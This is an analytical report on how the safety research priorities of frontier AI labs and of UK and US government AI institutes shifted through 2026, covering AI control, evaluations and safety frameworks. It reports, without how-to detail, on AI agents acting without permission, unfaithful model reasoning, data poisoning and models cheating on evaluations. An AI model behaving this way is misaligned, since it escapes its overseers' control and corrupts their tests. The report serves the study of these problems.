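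Some research on multi-agent safety now exists, but there still seems to be little of it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. The blog has more on unlearning and related methods, with three posts between August 2025 and July 2026 on keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model or confining it to one part. None of the blog's posts up to July 2026 fall under safety by design.

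The number of posts on Anthropic's blog is not comparable to the count of 80 papers, because Anthropic uses the blog partly for early findings that it does not think deserve a full publication, and its interpretability team publishes elsewhere. The posts show that Anthropic's researchers worked on these subjects, and perhaps that they spent a good deal of time on model organisms.

Honesty had only three papers in the 2024 count, but it has since become a priority for both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though their conclusions differ. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic found in April 2025 that this text does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, which casts doubt on relying on it to detect problems. Shah and Farquhar (2026) claim in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's research moved the field away from the belief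 that such reasoning is often unfaithful. In September 2026, Shah and Anca Dragan argued in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, that developers must try to keep this reasoning readable.

For OpenAI, the 2025 survey lists a study of whether models resist attacks better when given more computing power to answer a question, and an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misalignment. The labs were already researching both areas in 2024, and neither item shows whether OpenAI began researching AI control.

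By 2026, the safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were describing work closely tied to products. Shah and Farquhar wrote that their Google DeepMind team now focuses more on "landing things in production". Anthropic lists evaluation, oversight and training its Claude models, including work on their ideal persona, among its alignment team's main tasks. This is roughly what one would expect if commercial incentives drove the research. But a team that believes dangerous AI may arrive soon would also want its methods in use, so the change does not show which motive matters more.

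### Safety frameworks and research priorities

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for testing its models for severe risks and for responding if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. The frameworks most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make AI progress much faster.

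Anthropic's framework covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber operations, and autonomous AI research. OpenAI's list was similar, but left out radiological and nuclear weapons. Of the three, only Google DeepMind gave misalignment its own category, and it also added harmful manipulation.

Most of the labs' 80 papers were about human feedback or interpretability, while the frameworks cover misuse much more. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are also on the US centre's list of demonstrable risks and within UK AISI's domains, so the frameworks overlap with government mandates much more than the papers do.

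Neither comparison is wrong. A framework lists the dangers a company should check for before it releases a model, and checking for a well-understood danger may need little new research. The labs can agree with governments that biological weapons are among the worst risks and still assign most of their researchers to alignment, because nobody knows how to solve it. The frameworks are also similar partly because sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one.

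### A disbanded team and a dropped pledge

In the same month, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to align AI systems more capable than people. The team hoped to use AI for some of this research. It had used GPT-4, for example, to write explanations of what individual neurons do in GPT-2, a much older model.

*OpenAI's Long-Term AI Risk Team Has Disbanded* (Wired, 2024) reports that Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said he left after disagreements over the company's priorities and his team's resources. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's work across its wider research. Both accounts can be true, since a company can spread work across other teams and also give it fewer resources. Without staff or computing figures from before and after the team disbanded, we cannot tell how much OpenAI's priorities changed.

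Leike joined Anthropic to continue research on using AI to make AI safer, and some of OpenAI's work clearly continued there. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had trained GPT-4 on GPT-2's judgments to test whether a strong model can do well under a weak supervisor, as it would have to if people supervised AI more capable than themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI agents had worked on this problem on their own and outperformed human researchers. The problem may have gained attention at Anthropic while losing it at OpenAI, a change that could easily be lost in an average across the labs.

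Anthropic later weakened a commitment of its own. METR's December 2025 comparison lists it among eight companies whose frameworks set conditions for halting a model's development. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning seems to be that a company that pauses without such a lead will be overtaken by a competitor.

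Dropping a pledge to pause does not by itself change a lab's research priorities, but it may affect them indirectly. Under the old policy, a missing safeguard could halt a valuable model, so even executives who cared only about revenue had a reason to pay for research on safeguards. The new policy weakens that reason whenever a competitor is close behind.

### What the labs do not publish

Unpublished research could distort all of this evidence. Delaney and colleagues suspected that companies withhold robustness research especially often. If the labs had published only half of their robustness research, the full total would be 20 robustness papers out of 90, or 22% instead of 13%. Robustness would narrowly overtake interpretability, but human feedback would still come first with 34%. Robustness would match human feedback only if the labs had withheld about two thirds of their robustness research.

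The labs also have a reason to keep research on human feedback secret, since it improves their products and would help competitors. Counting unpublished work could therefore increase human feedback's lead over other areas. The finding that it came first in 2024 is fairly safe, but the order of the areas below it is not.

Changes in secrecy are a bigger problem for judging trends, because a lab that publishes fewer papers on a subject may have lost interest in it or may only be publishing less of its work. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, and the fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, and that it was shifting from pure research to building the Gemini models.

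Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the growth of control research. A lab could have worked on control privately before 2024 and released the results later, but the field barely existed then, and Google DeepMind changed its research plan and team structure as well as what it published. Control therefore probably grew from almost nothing to a recognised area of research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its share of their effort is unknown, and may become harder to estimate from papers as more safety work goes directly into products.

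## What the government institutes chose to research, before and after the turn to security

As Anthropic and Google DeepMind took up control research, governments stopped describing their own work as AI safety. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its centre that June and again in autumn 2026. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its advisory consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

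One could argue from this that governments and labs moved apart:

1. The new names marked a new remit.
2. The new remit changed what the institutes researched.
3. The labs made no such change.

Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow without evidence about the direction of the change. An institute that changes its research while the labs' research stays the same could move towards the labs or away from them. For example, an institute that gave up studying bias and hired alignment researchers would have changed a great deal but ended up closer to the labs.

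### Which new names came with a new remit

The American institute's remit changed in 2025. Its strategic vision of May 2024 had covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). One of its three goals was to advance the science of AI safety, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024).

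A year later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six duties for the centre, and public safety and individual rights are not among them. Two involve assessing adversaries' AI systems, and a third is to coordinate testing with other agencies, including the Department of Defense and the intelligence services. Lutnick complained in the statement that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", but national security became the main criterion for choosing which capabilities the centre should evaluate.

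It is less clear whether officials thought they were creating a different organisation. Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the press release kept "safety" in the centre's name and gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. Either the plan changed late, or officials regarded the six duties as much the same job as the old one. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the renamed centre as focusing more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

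The 2026 renaming, by contrast, changed almost nothing except wording. The six duties that NIST now lists for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) are the same as in June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI". The presidential order behind the new vocabulary did not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. In Marine Corps guidance on the order, "SI" covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. Congress may still choose another name, as a bill that the House Science Committee (2026) considered in June would set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

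Britain falls between these two cases. Ministers removed bias and freedom of speech from UK AISI's remit and added criminal misuse, but left most of it unchanged. Three months after "Security" replaced "Safety" in its name, the institute still described itself as the world's largest government team for "AI safety and security research".

The institutes' new names therefore marked a new remit in the United States in 2025 and partly did so in Britain, but did not in the United States in 2026.

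### UK AISI's research before and after its renaming

In 2024 UK AISI's work was mostly measurement, judging by the index of its blog, *Updates on AISI's work*. In May it reported on tests of leading models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and of how well their safeguards worked, a month after releasing Inspect, its software for running such tests. It also asked people whether they wanted AI to be more human-like, and paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how far AI might automate their own work. In August it announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, with a focus on loss of control.

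The biggest change came in March 2025, a few weeks after the renaming. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that models' capabilities were improving much faster than anyone's ability to make them safe. The institute had spent the past year building evaluations, and it would now do and fund more research on reducing the risks. It was hiring for a safeguards team to counter misuse, and for control and alignment teams to counter loss of control.

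By the time of its 6 May 2025 agenda, UK AISI had six risk domains, two teams working on better measurement in general, and these three teams working on solutions. The table compares the agenda with what the blog covered in 2024.

| Area | On the blog in 2024 | In the agenda of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Tests of leading models | Continues, with more realistic simulated attacks planned |
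| Chemical and biological risks | Tests of leading models | Continues, but staff withhold the details |
| Criminal misuse | No posts | New team |
| Autonomous systems | Tests of AI agents; plans for safety cases | Continues, with tests of misaligned behaviour planned |
| Human influence | Study of human-like AI | Continues |
| Societal resilience | Call for grant applications | New research activity for 2025 |
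| Safeguards | Tests of effectiveness | Tests, and research on better safeguards |
| Control | No research posts | Own team |
| Alignment | No research posts | Own team |
| Bias and freedom of speech | No posts | Absent |

The ministers' exclusion of bias and freedom of speech probably stopped very little work. None of the 23 blog posts from 2024 mentions either subject in its title or summary, though some work may never have reached the blog. UK AISI also continued to study more than security under its new name. Its agenda includes people's emotional attachment to chatbots, their overreliance on AI, and disruption to the labour market. In 2026 it published research on flattery by chatbots and on how much AI models help workers with common tasks.

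The labs had neglected several of these subjects. UK AISI planned to study whether AI agents could destabilise markets by interacting with one another, while Delaney and colleagues found no multi-agent safety papers from the three main labs. UK AISI also had a team running experiments on manipulation and persuasion, on which Strauss and colleagues found only a handful of company papers. Government and lab research in these areas looks more like a division of labour than convergence.

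UK AISI's work on control is about as close as government research could get to the labs' own problems. It set up its control team around the time that control research was growing at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the team works mainly on AI systems that labs use internally. These systems may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure, which would give them an unusual opportunity to cause loss of control.

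### Alignment as a shared area with different methods

UK AISI almost certainly also moved closer to the labs when it hired an alignment team, at least if alignment counts as a single area, because it had started so far from them. Of the 80 lab papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, 50 were on human feedback or interpretability, and none of UK AISI's 2024 posts was on either. D, the index of dissimilarity, can't be lower than the share of effort that one side gives to areas the other ignores, so D between UK AISI's and the labs' published work was at least about 0.6 in 2024. The figure is rough because it compares papers with blog posts, and UK AISI may have done some research in these areas without announcing it.

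UK AISI's alignment team first aimed to make AI systems honest even if they become much more capable than people. Its preferred method was debate between AI systems before a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, was the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed it. Debate is one of the speculative methods that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect in favour of ones that already work, so the team's research is weaker evidence that government and company priorities converged.

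The team hoped to support debate with what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that *if* training has converged (settled on its final solution), then some claim about the model, such as that it is honest, must hold. Researchers then need separate evidence that training converges. It might not if, for example, the model tries too few different behaviours during training to find the best one. Asymptotic guarantees are a compromise between experiments and full formal proofs. Experiments show that a model behaved well in the cases tested, which may not tell us how it will behave in new ones. A formal proof that a system always meets a specification would be much stronger, but few people expect to have one soon for a large model.

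The team also planned to work on a known flaw in debate. A dishonest debater may be able to produce, fairly quickly, an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to find the mistake, leaving a judge with limited time no good way to tell who was right. The team was optimistic about solving this, but warned that a solution might depend on strict assumptions, which the team would then try to relax. It also wanted experiments to check whether such arguments occur in practice as the theory predicts.

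Little of this resembles the work that Shah and colleagues described at Google DeepMind, where researchers preferred techniques that developers could quickly add to existing training. UK AISI moved towards the labs in 2025 if we treat alignment as a single category, but if we count theoretical and practical alignment research separately, it may have moved mostly into work the labs were not doing. Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends on whether we care about the problem or the method. The difference in methods is probably good for the field, since a government copy of the labs' alignment teams would add less.

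### Counting UK AISI's posts

UK AISI's blog index is a rough check on whether the agenda led to actual work. It listed 97 posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. The labels below are UK AISI's own.

| Label | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 26 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| Red Team | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Engineering | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Human Influence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Control | 0 | 4 | 0 |
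| Safety Cases | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chem-Bio | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysis | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model Transparency | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No label | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 41 |

UK AISI published on cyber risk and was still doing control research in 2026, but the labels on its posts don't show either. Ten posts have "cyber" in their titles, and all are among the 27 with no label. The July 2026 post from its Control Red Team is labelled "Red Team". The "Organisation" label covers everything from recruitment to the first joint tests with the Americans, so its fall from 17 posts to nine mainly shows that the young institute was finding better labels for its research.

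Sorting the posts by title and summary works better, though it takes some judgment. By that method, about one post in 2024 was mainly about loss of control, which covers AI systems acting against people's intentions and research on preventing this. There were about seven such posts in 2025 and 11 in 2026, so their share rose from 4% to 21% and then 27%. Another reader might classify two or three posts differently, but the share would still have risen from 2024. All seven of the 2025 posts appeared after the renaming.

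Research on cyber risk also grew, but later. All ten posts with "cyber" in the title are from 2026, and the earliest appeared more than a year after UK AISI became a security institute. (One of the ten, the report on agents that acted without permission during a test, is also about loss of control.) The models' improving cyber skills are a more convincing explanation for this growth than the institute's new name. If the name had caused it, the posts might have started sooner, although research takes time to write up. UK AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every few months, and it wrote separate posts on the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

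The count does not measure money or staff. A post announcing that public and private funding for alignment research had reached £27m counts the same as one about a software tool. A team that reports on every major new model will also write more posts than a team that works on one hard proof for two years. Chemical and biological research is surely underrepresented, since UK AISI keeps much of it secret. Unlabelled posts have no date, so their year must be inferred from their position in the list.

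Still, the count is consistent with the agenda. UK AISI added research on loss of control soon after it dropped "safety" from its name, and was still publishing on the subject twenty months later.

### What the US centre tested

The US centre's research is harder to follow because most of it is secret. In August 2024 the centre made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as MeriTalk reported. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST.

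Two details of these evaluations suggest that the centre mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be to the country, rather than to help a company train a better-behaved one. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure what a model could do in the worst case. This capability evaluation reveals little about whether the released product would refuse to help a criminal. Evaluators from across the government can also take part, and they give feedback through a task force of national security experts that the centre convenes. NIST does, however, also hope that companies will make voluntary improvements.

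The centre's prominent public assessments, however, have shifted from American to Chinese models. In late 2024 the centre and UK AISI published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. Since the centre was renamed in 2025, the individual models in these assessments have been Chinese, including several from DeepSeek (DeepSeek V4 Pro among them), Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3, which the centre also tested jointly with UK AISI.

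Publication exaggerates the centre's apparent turn from safety to rivalry, although its remit does include assessing adversaries' AI. American companies share their unreleased models under negotiated agreements, which may limit what the centre can publish. It can download an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers anyone can copy) and report what it finds without anyone's permission. The 40 or more evaluations may therefore well have been mostly of American models. UK AISI also studied GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and asked how many months they were behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The same test can inform both safety researchers worried about models that nobody can recall and officials worried about falling behind rival countries.

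The centre then published less overall. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In the article, Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that by treating model safety as a national security matter the administration was drawing attention away from AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

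Toh's criticism fits the centre's list of duties, which no longer includes individual rights. It fits the wider agency less well, because when NIST relaunched its consortium in May 2026, one of the six task groups it announced was on bias and the limitations of generative AI. British ministers did rule out work on bias, although they had kept much more of their institute's safety research than the US had.

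### How loss of control came back under a security remit

On paper, the US centre's focus on "demonstrable risks" left little room for research on loss of control in 2025. Its remit gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and a danger from AI systems that did not exist yet would have been hard to demonstrate. But these were only examples, and loss of control had become demonstrable by the summer of 2026, when several companies and UK AISI had reported AI agents that broke into other people's systems or otherwise acted without permission.

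On 16 October 2026 the centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance for organisations that train or test AI agents. They defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits set by its operator. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an outsider tricks an agent into doing harm, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the incident is not mainly a control incident.

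That definition clearly separates loss of control from misuse, as a safety researcher would want. But two security agencies wrote it with the centre, and the three based the guidance on existing procedures for handling cyberattacks. The guidance also drew on the centre's experience of testing frontier models, and on comments from a new group in NIST's consortium that studies what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST is now considering a two-part update to its general incident guidance, with one part on cyberattacks involving AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

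The document is guidance rather than research, and a centre with $10m a year can't do much of either. But it does show that the security remit allowed work on loss of control without new duties.

The US centre moved closer to the labs in some ways and further away in others. It dropped individual rights as a priority, which made it a little more like the labs, which were also paying less attention to bias. Its guidance on agents brought it closer to their growing work on control. Its assessments of foreign rivals took it further away, because the labs' safety researchers have no equivalent task. If the centre devoted a quarter of its effort to those assessments, D between it and the labs would be at least 0.25, however it divided the rest. No public budget shows the actual share, so we can't tell which of these changes was largest. Based on the centre's duties alone, my best guess is that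 it diverged from the labs in 2025, but the secret evaluations could easily outweigh everything it has published.

### Other countries' institutes

Australia's institute appears to give priority to evaluation, the subject of its partnership with UK AISI. In May 2026 the two agreed to collaborate on best practices in testing AI and to share research findings. Evaluation is also the main focus of the international network to which UK AISI belongs, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A joint exercise in July 2025 tested how AI agents handled sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

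These joint projects are weak evidence of what any one country cares about most. Institutes can compare test methods without revealing secrets or agreeing about regulation, and a country might join a test that it would never have paid for alone. Determining whether the institutes of Canada, Japan and Singapore, or the European Union's AI Office, moved towards the labs' priorities would require their own agendas and budgets. The British and American results shouldn't be assumed to hold for them, especially since Britain and the United States themselves diverged.

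### Whether the labs stood still

The labs kept the word "safety", but their work on cyber risk appears to have grown. This counts against the third claim in the argument for divergence, that the labs made no turn to security of their own. In September 2025 UK AISI wrote about its continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. The following month it published research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data used to train a model. By late 2025 the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all covered cyberattacks. MeriTalk reported that in 2026 Anthropic discussed its Mythos Preview model with American officials because of the model's advanced hacking skills.

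Most of this evidence comes from governments and journalists and concerns particular projects. It doesn't show how many people at any lab work on cyber risk or whether their share of the safety staff has grown. The 2024 baseline doesn't help either, because Delaney and colleagues left out research on using AI to protect computer networks. Their count would have missed even a large defensive programme at a lab.

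There is a better reason to doubt the claim, which is that the labs had been doing security research all along under another name. Robustness research, which deals partly with hostile inputs, made up 13% of the labs' papers in the 2024 count. It is also what "AI security" used to mean. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe how the early field concentrated on inputs that fool an image classifier, and on poisoned training data. They now use the term for a much wider set of problems:

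- protecting the critical parts of AI systems, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a model), from theft;
- testing whether models increase the risk of cyberattacks;
- writing security standards for AI;
- using AI to improve cyber defences;
- containing and controlling AI agents that may be malicious.

The last of these is AI control, or very close to it. An institute that switched from "safety" to "security" in this sense would not have to give up research on loss of control, because the term includes it. Gekker and colleagues deliberately exclude an even broader usage, in which AI security also covers AI's role in national security strategy. The American remit, which covers rivals and international competition, is much closer to that usage than the British one.

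Their paper also gives some idea of how important loss of control is within the field. The team interviewed senior people in AI, cybersecurity and government, and then held a workshop at which 14 participants scored possible projects. Of the ten projects they rated most important, three concern AI agents acting outside their limits:

| Rank by importance | Project | Connection to loss of control |
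|---|---|---|
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Setting and auditing what an agent may do |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Proving that a system can't take certain dangerous or unaligned actions |
| 10 | Risk management for agentic AI | Assessing and containing increasingly autonomous systems |

Another project, on the risk of an AI system attacking the computers it runs on, came fifth in a separate ranking by cost-effectiveness. It could count as either safety or security research.

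Formal verification falls under safety by design, the category for methods that allow formal proofs. The labs published only two papers in that category, and Delaney and colleagues did not expect the labs' incentives to change much. Security specialists want something similar because they would like to rule out an attack completely instead of making it less likely. A government could therefore fund this neglected safety research from a security budget, and might get approval more easily that way.

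The rankings don't measure research effort, and the workshop had only 14 people. Some of the authors work for companies that sell security testing or tools for overseeing AI agents, and they acknowledge that their recommendations could bring those companies business. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the others, had independent reviewers check for this. Even if the rankings are unbiased, seven of the ten projects rated most important are mainly about other things, such as preventing the theft of models, writing more secure code and sharing information about attacks. The top-rated project is a national strategy for deterring foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI, which is a job for a government, not a lab's safety team.

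## Evaluation science as shared work

The strongest argument that government and lab priorities converged is that both groups test models. Both publish their evaluation methods and use some of the same software and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). No American or British law forced the labs to take part in government testing, and publicity seems a poor explanation because a lab can praise safety without giving officials an unreleased model. A natural conclusion is that both groups came to rank evaluation highly as a research problem.

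It is fairly easy to check whether labs and governments share methods and tests, but much harder to check why. They could also agree on how to evaluate capabilities but not on how to evaluate alignment.

### Published methods

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes three tiers of testing that the institute was piloting. Light tests are automated and take a few days. If they suggest that a model has become more capable in a dangerous area, staff spend a week or two on standard tests, working by hand to draw out its best performance. If those results are also worrying, experts may probe the model for several weeks. Researchers may also compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine.

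The labs have described a similar process through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* says a developer can start by comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can test the new model for particular skills that experts believe an attacker would need to cause serious harm. The most demanding option is to simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model's help.

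Both procedures begin with quick tests and save the more demanding ones for models that need them. They differ on how much the quick tests can show. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a developer can clear a weaker model by showing that it performs worse than one already judged safe. UK AISI warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, and thought the science too young for any outside evaluator to certify a system as safe. A lab with many models to release has more reason than a government tester to want quick tests to be enough.

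Governments have also tried to agree on methods with one another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. It was founded in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it listed eight points of agreement and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should:

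- decide what a test is for before they run it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its ordinary performance, depending on the purpose;
- check for faults, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- give estimates of uncertainty and design tests that resemble real use;
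- consider different languages and cultures.

Most of this is good practice in any science, and it's hard to imagine a lab objecting. The table compares the network's positions on harder, more informative questions with those in the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

| Question | International network | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Should a test rest on a theory of how the harm would happen? | No agreement | Yes, with advice from experts |
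| Should evaluators test whole products as well as models? | Yes, but no agreement on how | Yes |
| How much should evaluators publish? | Enough for others to repeat the test, but no agreement on what to withhold | Some of the questions, with the rest kept secret |
| Should evaluators compare a model with existing tools? | Not on the list | In many cases |

UK AISI was closer to the labs than to some other governments on theories of harm. It began mapping pathways to harm in 2024, and said that without this work it could not turn test results into assessments of risk. Some members of the network may mainly want to know whether a model is good enough for their own businesses and civil servants to use, and a test for that doesn't need a theory of how an attack would unfold.

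The network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance in July 2026. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), a fair comparison always requires scoring every model's answers in the same way, but it doesn't require giving every model the same prompts and settings. If evaluators want to know the most that each model can do, a prompt that suits one model may conceal another's ability.

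The guidance draws heavily on a draft by the US centre, which had taken part in the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026) said the centre would continue to promote both good measurement and American interests in the network's discussions. Members have divided up some open questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute wrote about how to test whole systems, Canada's about what to disclose, and France's about what to prioritise when money is short.

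Governments and frontier labs both publish evaluation methods, although the US centre stopped releasing its research in 2026. The two sides also broadly agree on how to run a capability evaluation.

### Shared tools and separate tests

Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, is the best example of a shared tool. It lets researchers set up a test, run it on different models, score the results and record each step. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to its code, and a companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Its creator, JJ Allaire, wanted governments, researchers and labs to be able to use it together.

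UK AISI names METR, Apollo Research (another group that tests AI models) and other government institutions as users of Inspect, but no frontier labs. Apollo gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months. Labs may well use Inspect without announcing it, but its success is better evidence that outside testers share a standard than that governments and labs do.

Governments and frontier labs share some benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum mentions SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, as a common test of whether a model can work by itself, and the US centre has used a version of it. But a shared benchmark doesn't guarantee comparable results, as the two institutes' joint tests show.

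Their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 covered biology, cyber skills and software development for both models, and safeguards for Claude only. The exercise was joint, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the institutes' tests as "separate but complementary". The table combines the main scores from that report with those from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

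| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: apprentice-level cyber challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US centre: improving an AI model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

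The institutes' cyber results differed for both models. Claude scored slightly below the best comparison model in the American tests and above it in the British tests. o1 scored above the best comparison model in the American tests and below it in the British tests. NIST warns that some of these gaps may be due to chance, and the institutes used different tasks. But an official who saw only one country's result could have been misled about whether a new model was an advance.

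A second oddity is that scores for the same models changed between November and December. The four comparison models in December were the upgraded Claude and three others, all tested in November under the same names. The best score among these four rose from 36% to 46% on the British cyber tests and from 47% to 58% on general reasoning, but fell from 57% to 49% on the American test of improving an AI model. Either the testers changed something, such as the tasks or the software around the models, or the scores vary a good deal from one run to the next.

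Evaluators have something to study together partly because test results are sensitive to how the tests are run. The network's July 2025 joint exercise on AI agents was mainly meant to examine testing methods, not to rank the models. UK AISI reported that in earlier exercises, "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

### How a limit on computing changes the result

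One such change is in how much computing power the tester allows. An agent uses tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, to plan, take steps and check its work. Evaluators usually stop it after a fixed number of tokens, and the run counts as a failure even if the agent was about to succeed.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported in 2026 that evaluators needed large token budgets to see what recent models could do. UK AISI staff then extended the work to other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including ones in software engineering, mathematics and medicine.

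The token budget can have a very large effect on measured capability. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks, which is the length of task they complete four times out of five, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. The most advanced models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and the same models had a horizon of about 14 hours with 50 million.

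A token limit affects long tasks most, because agents generally need more tokens for work that would take a person longer. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that UK AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low limit therefore effectively removes the hardest tasks from the test, although they are still recorded as failures.

A token limit can also make progress look slower than it is. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, UK AISI had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. If that percentage applied to the earlier estimate, the doubling time would be about three months (4.7 ÷ 1.6). The difference matters to a government deciding how long it has to prepare.

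More computing doesn't always improve performance. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code it has written.

Labs and governments share this problem, but it is much worse for governments. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million raises an agent's limit twentyfold, and labs own or rent computing power on a scale that no government institute can match. The French institute sensibly advises evaluators with little money to start with light tests and do more only if those tests find something. But a light test of a new model may find nothing because it stopped too early. NAAIMES treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

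UK AISI is trying to find the smallest evaluation budget that still gives an informative result, and to predict the results of high-budget evaluations from low-budget ones. A lab would benefit from both, so the research could be equally useful to government and labs, whichever funds it.

### How cheating changes the result

A low limit on computing makes models look weaker than they are, while cheating can make them look stronger. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as an action outside the scope or rules of a task that achieves the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

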